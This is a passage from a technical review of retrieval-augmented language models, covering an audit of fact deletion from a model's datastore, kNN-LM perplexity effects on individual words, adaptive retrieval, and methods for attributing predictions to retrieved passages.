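Zhao and colleagues offer separate evidence on whether the weights store the facts. A network trained normally on the TOFU material quickly became better at predicting the factual values, while a second network, trained with the values left out of the objective, stayed bad at predicting them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second network was never trained to produce a value at that point in the text. It would probably have done badly there even if it had learned the fact some other way.

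### Three states and thirteen databases

Raeesi and Roed published a more detailed test in July 2026. They tested the 382-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had released, asking it about each fact in three states: with the full datastore, with the fact deleted and retrieval on, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off.

When Raeesi and Roed deleted a fact, they removed its entry and every other entry that stated the same fact under different names. They used a list of aliases to find these entries, which had to match the deleted fact in subject, relation and value. They then checked that no matching entry remained.

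Each fact f gets two scores after it is deleted from the datastore. The leakage score, L(f), is 1 if the model still answers correctly with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise. The score for retrieval-mediated correctness, R(f), is 1 if the model answers correctly with retrieval on but not with it off, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many facts, L estimates how often the model's weights supply the answer after a deletion, and R estimates how often the remaining datastore entries supply it.

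The facts came from thirteen databases. One used the database that Zhao and colleagues had released. Raeesi and Roed built the other twelve, with four variants for each of three subjects (countries, politicians and sports):

- **Base** contains each fact once, in its standard form.
- **Alias** contains the facts only under alternative names.
- **Noise** adds decoys, which are other entries with the same answer.
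- **Collision** adds near misses, which have the same subject but a different answer.

These thirteen databases held only about 100 to 240 facts each, for a total of 2,038 facts to delete. Raeesi and Roed asked about each fact in six ways, such as a direct question or a sentence to complete, so the 12,228 deletions they report are combinations of a fact and a prompt. Many facts probably appear in more than one database, since Noise and Collision are extensions of Base.

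With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 of 12,228 cases (0.11%). It gave that answer far more often with retrieval on. The table shows accuracy before deletion and the sum of L and R after deletion, which is the share of cases the model got right in at least one of the two deleted states.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion | After as a share of before |
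|---|---|---|---|
| Released | about 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

For Noise, accuracy fell from 33% before deletion to 13.6% after, so the model still kept about two fifths of its original accuracy.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Of the 418 answers that retrieval rescued in the Noise databases, 377 were about countries. The F1 score for word overlap fell only from 58 to 36 for countries, but from 44 to 5 for sports. For politicians it was already zero before deletion, so that database lowers the average without testing forgetting. The Base and Alias databases for sports had the same problem, with scores of 1 or less before deletion.

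The result for the released database is the most relevant to normal use, but it is based on only 100 facts. After deletion, retrieval recovered 4 of 600 answers. Raeesi and Roed leave an audit of the full database of 54.6 million facts to future work, so this test apparently used only part of it. The full database would contain more entries that could supply a deleted answer.

The wording of the prompt mattered less after deletion. F1 scores across prompts ranged from 17 to 57 with the full database, but only from about 7 to 10 after deletion with retrieval on. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the remaining entries, not the wording, determine how much of a deleted fact survives.

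### Why two of the measures must agree

Raeesi and Roed also counted retrieval artifacts, which they define as answers that are correct after deletion with retrieval on, even though no retrieved entry matches the deleted fact. The artifact rate and R were almost identical for every database and prompt they tested. They prove that this agreement follows from the definitions when the weights don't leak the fact and the deletion is complete.

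Write G(f) = 1 if some retrieved entry still matches the deleted fact, and 0 otherwise. The artifact score is then

A(f) = [1 if the answer is correct with retrieval on, otherwise 0] · (1 − G(f))

The proof has two steps:

1. If the weights don't leak the fact, the answer with retrieval off is wrong. The second half of the definition of R(f) is then always true, so R(f) is 1 exactly when the answer with retrieval on is correct.
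2. If the deletion is complete, no retrieved entry can match the deleted fact. G(f) is therefore 0, and A(f) is also 1 exactly when the answer with retrieval on is correct.

So R(f) = A(f). Suppose someone deletes from the datastore the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, and the model still answers "Washington, D.C." with retrieval but not without it. Both scores are 1. If it instead answers "New York City" with retrieval, both are 0.

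The few exceptions in the data fit the proof. For direct questions on the sports Noise database, the artifact rate was 5.6% and R was 4.4%, a difference of 2 answers out of 160. The model leaked exactly two answers there. If it gave both correctly with retrieval on as well as off, they count as artifacts but not towards R.

The agreement follows from the definitions, so it isn't separate evidence that the surviving answers come from poor matches. Raeesi and Roed recognise this and treat the agreement as confirmation that their deletions were complete. That confirmation is limited, because they defined a match by the same kind of alias comparison they used for the deletions. If their list lacked an alias, an entry under that name would survive the deletion, and the artifact score would not count it as a copy of the fact.

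### Does 0.11% mean that the weights are empty?

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the model's weights behave almost as if they had never been trained on the facts. The leakage score supports only the claim that the model almost never produces the answer in this test. As with Co-LMLM, a model that has learned to look facts up may fail to answer without a lookup even when its weights contain the answer.

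Other results from the same type of model suggest that it can still produce some facts without the datastore. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the datastore of their 382-million-parameter model, it still scored 38.5% on T-REx, down from 58.1%. Co-LMLM also kept part of its T-REx score without retrieval. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

The two tests used different facts, and T-REx is easier because a model can guess some of the answers and the scoring is more lenient. But the audit's method may also account for much of the gap between 0.11% and 38.5%.

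One likely cause is how the audit switched retrieval off. A lookup then returns "unknown", according to Raeesi and Roed, who had also raised the probability of the markers that start a lookup so that the model would use them reliably. Zhao and colleagues had not trained the model to handle failed lookups, so it may continue from "unknown" instead of answering from memory. In their T-REx test, the model continued without a lookup when the search found no match.

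Scoring is another, because the audit counts an answer as leaked only if it matches the correct one exactly, apart from aliases and minor formatting. If the model continues a sentence with "Paris, the largest city in France", it has given the right capital but the answer doesn't match. The audit's tables suggest that such cases occurred. When the model had to continue a text about a country in the Base database with retrieval off, its leakage score was zero, but on average 18% of the words in the correct answer appeared somewhere in what it wrote. Some of these will be chance matches on words such as "City". At most 18 of the 100 answers can have appeared in full, so the true rate for these prompts is between 0 and 18%.

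Making many deletions doesn't help with either problem. When retrieval is off, deleting an entry has no effect on the model's answers, so the leakage score tests only the weights. Asking about the same fact in three variants of a database adds little information. In sports, for instance, the model leaked two answers to direct questions in each of the Base, Noise and Collision databases, and these may well be the same two.

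Raeesi and Roed did not compare the limited memory model with an ordinary network trained on the same text. If such a network answered many of the audit's questions correctly under the same scoring, the 0.11% would be good evidence that training had kept the facts out of the limited memory model. If it also scored close to zero, the questions would be too hard, or the scoring too strict, to show what either network knew.

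Deleting a fact from the released database stops the model from giving the exact answer in nearly every case, as long as the system works as it did in the audit. This doesn't show that the fact is gone from the model, because someone with access to the weights might still recover it by training the model further or prompting it in a way that avoids lookups.

### Artifact or surviving evidence?

Raeesi and Roed describe the correct answers that survive deletion as reconstructed from near neighbours. For example, after the entry on the US capital was deleted, the model took "Washington, D.C." from the entry on the seat of the US government. They count this answer as an artifact because the surviving entry has a different subject and relation. But that entry is good evidence for the answer, and a person who read it would also answer "Washington, D.C." The retrieved text drives the answer here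 as usual. The deletion failed because it left another statement of nearly the same fact in the datastore.

Other decoys provide no such evidence. One question about politicians asks who the 47th US president is, and a decoy names Donald Trump as the 45th. If someone deletes the fact that Trump is the 47th president and the model answers from the decoy, it gets the right name from an entry about a different presidency. This is an artifact in the usual sense, since the same kind of search would give a wrong answer about most other presidents.

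The artifact score treats retrieved entries that state or imply the answer the same as entries that merely contain the right word, so the 13.6% doesn't show how many answers had real support. Raeesi and Roed saved the retrieved entries for every question, so a reader could sort them into these two groups. Both are a problem for someone who wants private information removed, but entries that support the answer call for more thorough deletion, while entries that only contain the word call for a stricter search.

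The Collision results suggest that lucky matches are common. The entries added to the Collision database were supposed to lead to wrong answers, and sometimes they did, as when the model named New York City as the capital. But for countries, the model gave the deleted answer in 12.6% of cases with Collision and 4.8% with Base. This may be because the added entries gave the search more chances to find the right word by accident, since in many countries the largest city is also the capital.

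The search settings made such matches more likely. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) write in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the conference version of their earlier work, that a query for information outside the datastore causes a lookup failure that users can detect. Their system rejects any entry whose similarity to the query is below 0.6, but Raeesi and Roed overrode this rule in the audit. Keeping the rule would probably have turned some of the surviving answers into failed lookups, but a decoy similar enough to pass the threshold would still have supplied the answer. Raeesi and Roed suggest repeating the audit with different thresholds and search methods.

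They also propose two changes to the datastore. One is to store alternative names and paraphrases as pointers to a single record, so that deleting the record removes the fact in every form. This could cover the entry about the seat of government if the developers recognised it as a paraphrase when they added it. The other is to delete every entry with a high similarity score to the target in the search. That could catch paraphrases that nobody had linked to the record, but it might also delete the entry on the country's largest city, which nobody asked to remove. A test of this method would need to measure both how many deleted answers the model still gives and how many other answers it loses, as the two TOFU scores do.

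## Does a result for a whole datastore explain a single prediction?

Perplexity averages over every word in a text, so a datastore can lower it while making most individual predictions worse. He et al. (2021) found this pattern in a language model trained on Wikipedia that searched its own training text. Retrieval lowered perplexity on the test text from 18.66 to 16.65, but it made 61% of the words in the validation text less probable.

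Both can happen because, as shown earlier, a kNN-LM's datastore can help a prediction much more than it can hurt one. If λ is 0.25, a word can lose at most a quarter of its probability. Even if six words in ten lose that much, perplexity still falls if the other four each become more than about 1.54 times as probable.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found a similar split with GPT-2 small in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*. The datastore lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but made 58% of words less probable. Most predictions got worse within every part of speech. The share of predictions that improve can differ widely from the average effect. Fewer than 40% of adjectives became more probable, yet Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* that retrieval lowered another Wikipedia language model's perplexity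 on adjectives by 16%.

Rare words account for part of the losses. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text selected to contain many rare words. Adding the datastore lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68. However, for *FreeBSD*, the name of an operating system that occurred only six times in the datastore, the network's average probability was 0.320 and the datastore's was 0.029. Mixing them at λ = 0.25 lowers the average to about 0.25. For *song*, which occurred 67,141 times, the datastore's average was higher than the network's, at 0.525 compared with 0.421. When a word occurred fewer than ten times, the 1,024 retrieved neighbours usually did not include it.

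Nishida and colleagues conclude that predictions get worse mainly for rare words. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Song and colleagues found that predictions also got worse for most pronouns, which are very common.

### Skipping the search

If the datastore harms most predictions, a model should be able to skip it for many words without predicting much worse. He et al. trained a small network to choose λ separately for each word, based on the context vector, the language model's confidence in its top word, and the number of different words that had followed the last few words in the training text. The language model then skipped the search for the words with the lowest λ.

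On Wikipedia, the model skipped half of its searches and still reached a perplexity of 16.67, almost the same as when it searched for every word with a fixed λ. This was partly because it used better values of λ for the remaining words. Alon and colleagues report that the same method reached 16.35 when it skipped no searches, so skipping half of them raised perplexity by about 0.3 points, erasing a seventh of the datastore's benefit.

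With the news-trained network and the legal datastore, skipping just 10% of searches raised perplexity by 0.1 points, from 12.64 to 12.74. Alon and colleagues attribute the difference to the network, which is very poor at predicting legal text and has to predict alone whenever the model skips a search. After they trained the network on legal text, skipping half of the searches raised perplexity only from 7.81 to 7.91. The number of words that need the datastore therefore depends on what the network has already learned.

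The datastore can contribute to a prediction even when the model skips the search. Alon and colleagues built a version in which each entry also stores a pointer to the entry that came next in its source. If the next word in the text matches the one stored with a neighbour, the model can follow that neighbour's pointer instead of searching again. This avoided 81% of searches on Wikipedia without raising perplexity, and datastore entries still contributed to every prediction. In one case, a single search covered more than 200 tokens shared by two articles on silent films. Explaining a word in that passage would require a log of the pointers as well as the searches.

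### Close and distant neighbours

The small network from He and colleagues set λ without using the search results. Drozdov and colleagues sorted predictions by the similarity of the closest neighbour and divided them into 20 equal groups. The datastore helped most in the groups with the closest neighbours.

Dividing the similarity scores into 32 groups, each with its own λ, lowered perplexity to 15.50, compared with 16.12 with a fixed λ and 18.65 without a datastore. A close neighbour is therefore a useful sign that retrieval will help the average word in a group, but it doesn't establish that retrieval helped with any particular word.

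Much of the datastore's benefit on Wikipedia came from passages that shared long strings of words with the test text. When Drozdov and colleagues removed passages that shared eight or more consecutive words with it, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.6. On a collection of books, it shrank only from 7.0 points to 6.0. They also removed the text around each match, in 200-token windows, so some of the loss may come from removing related text rather than the matching words.

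### Text that the model writes itself

Large gains on a minority of words may not improve the text a model generates. Wang, Song and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without a datastore. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the one written without retrieval 51% of the time.

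Automatic scores were mixed. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with the datastore. But the text became harder for the larger GPT-3 to predict, with perplexity rising from 13.1 to 14.8.

Wang, Song and colleagues suggest two reasons. Small losses on most words may cancel the large gains on a few, and the search may work less well when its query contains the model's own words. As the text grew longer, the datastore's probabilities spread over more words faster than the network's did. This fits the second reason, but they did not test either reason separately. They also used a small network and a λ chosen to lower perplexity, so other settings may produce better text.

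The datastore may have changed what the model wrote even though the quality was equal. Drawing a word at random from the mixed probabilities is equivalent to drawing it from the datastore's probabilities with chance λ and from the network's otherwise. At λ = 0.25, about one word in four would come from the datastore, and each would change the context for everything after it. The experiment excluded the least probable words before drawing, so the exact share there may differ. The quality scores measured only whether the text got better, so finding out how much the datastore changed it would require comparing the texts themselves.

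### The Harry Potter examples

Min and colleagues present single passages to show where SILO's predictions come from. The *Azkaban* example used earlier pairs a passage from the fourth novel with a prediction in the sixth. In their second example, an excerpt from the sixth novel ends at "a jet of", and the next words in the novel are *green light*, the sign of a killing curse. The top-ranked passage, again from the fourth novel, also describes a jet of green light. They write that the model can give the right word a high probability by retrieving relevant context like this.

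The only effect Min and colleagues measured is the change in perplexity when they removed the series from the datastore. Perplexity is averaged over every word in a book, so the other novels may have made many words less probable even though they helped on average. Min and colleagues don't report the probability of *Azkaban* or *green* with and without the displayed passage.

The second passage also contains evidence for *red*, because its sentence goes on to mention a jet of red light from Harry's wand. The passage therefore puts two entries in the datastore for contexts that end in "a jet of", one for *green* and one for *red*. The display highlights *green* but doesn't show the weight of either entry.

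The closest neighbour may point to the wrong word. In an example from Drozdov and colleagues, a sentence by Thoreau describes floating down a river's "historic *stream*". The closest neighbour, from a travel book, continued with *French*, while a neighbour that continued with *stream* ranked 42nd. A user shown only the top passage would not have seen the one that supported *stream*.

To test whether the displayed passage caused the model to predict *Azkaban*, one would compare the word's original probability with its probability after each of three changes: deleting the passage and leaving its place empty, deleting it and letting the next-nearest neighbour take its place, and replacing it with a copy that names another prison.

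In a kNN-LM, the edited copy keeps its rank in the search because a key represents only the words before the one it predicts, so the entry's whole weight goes to the new prison's name. In the earlier invented example, *Azkaban* would fall from 0.14 to 0.015 and the other name would gain 0.125. Deleting the passage and leaving the gap empty would also leave *Azkaban* at 0.015. An experimenter can calculate all three results from a saved list of neighbours, without running the network again.

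### Vote share and deletion effect

A kNN-LM also provides a number that needs no deletion: each neighbour's share of the datastore's vote. Call this share s, and let P be the datastore's total probability for the word that the neighbour supports. The neighbour supplies λ · s of the word's final probability. If someone deletes it and nothing takes its place, the final probability falls by

λ · s · (1 − P) / (1 − s)

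The two amounts are equal if no other neighbour supports the word, because P then equals s. If others do support it, they gain weight when the formula rescales the votes, and the fall is smaller than λ · s. If all the neighbours support the word, P is 1 and deleting any one of them changes nothing.

In the opera example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the top neighbour had 0.356 of the retrieval weight, and all the neighbours predicting *Carmen* had 0.624 in total. At λ = 0.25, the top neighbour contributed 0.089 to the word's final probability of 0.28, but deleting it would lower that probability by only about 0.052, to 0.23. A neighbour's contribution to the calculated probability can therefore differ from the effect of removing it.

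Stock phrases can greatly widen the gap between a neighbour's share of the vote and the effect of deleting it. If ten copies of the same contract clause fill the list of neighbours, each has a tenth of the vote, but deleting one has no effect. Deleting all ten might change the prediction completely. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the effect of adding a neighbour to every possible subset of the others. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a kNN-LM-style vote and counts a neighbour's addition only when it changes whether the generated word wins. Each of the ten copies would then receive a tenth of the credit.

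Xiao and colleagues use this method to explain retrieval-in-context models, which take no such vote. They build a small datastore from the text in the model's input and calculate the vote there. On two tests, their scores identified the supporting words 11–23% more accurately than other methods did. But text that supports an answer may not have caused it, and the scores describe the vote, which is a substitute for the network's own computation.

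### One passage in a model's input

To test how one document affects a retrieval-in-context model's prediction, you have to change the input and run the model again. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and measures how much its probability falls when one document is removed. The remaining documents keep their labels because renumbering them could change the probability of an answer that cites them.

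A passage can matter even if deleting it has little effect, because another passage may repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this with 157 facts from long documents with text and images. For 41–56% of the facts, hiding one copy made that copy look unnecessary, but hiding every copy changed the answer. Hiding random areas of the same size changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers.

A model's weights can also hide a passage's effect by supplying the same information. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage about which versions of the software library pandas support a certain command. If the weights already contain this information, the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages might throw away the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

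Editing the retrieved passages gives a clearer result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, such as a date, in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that gave either the original or the replacement value gave the original, which must have come from the weights. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the rate was 4.6% when they changed the date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they changed it by 120 to 200 years.

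In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers that came from the weights still cited a passage. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect these answers by deleting one passage at a time, but this separated them from the other answers only weakly, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic checks of whether a passage supported the answer did no better than chance. Most answers followed the text, but a user can't tell from an answer and its citation whether that answer did.

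### What to tell a user

A system that uses a kNN-LM can accurately report that a passage supplied 0.089 of the 0.28 probability the model gave to *Carmen*, and how far that probability would fall without the passage. Both figures apply to one word in one context, so an answer of 20 words needs 20 sets of figures, possibly from different passages. The figures also don't show that the passage supports the answer. For example, the text that led a model to name Asda as the UK's largest supermarket chain had a large effect on the answer but was not evidence for it.

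When a retrieval-in-context model's answer is displayed with a retrieved passage, the display alone shows only that the passage was in the model's input when it wrote the answer. Someone who reads the passage can confirm that it supports the answer, but this doesn't establish whether the passage caused the model to give that answer.

A stronger statement, such as "When we changed 1917 to 1921 in this passage, the model answered 1921," requires testing that particular answer. If the only test was deleting the passage and the answer stayed the same, the system can report that the passage agrees with the answer and that the model can also produce the answer without it, but not that the model ignored the passage.
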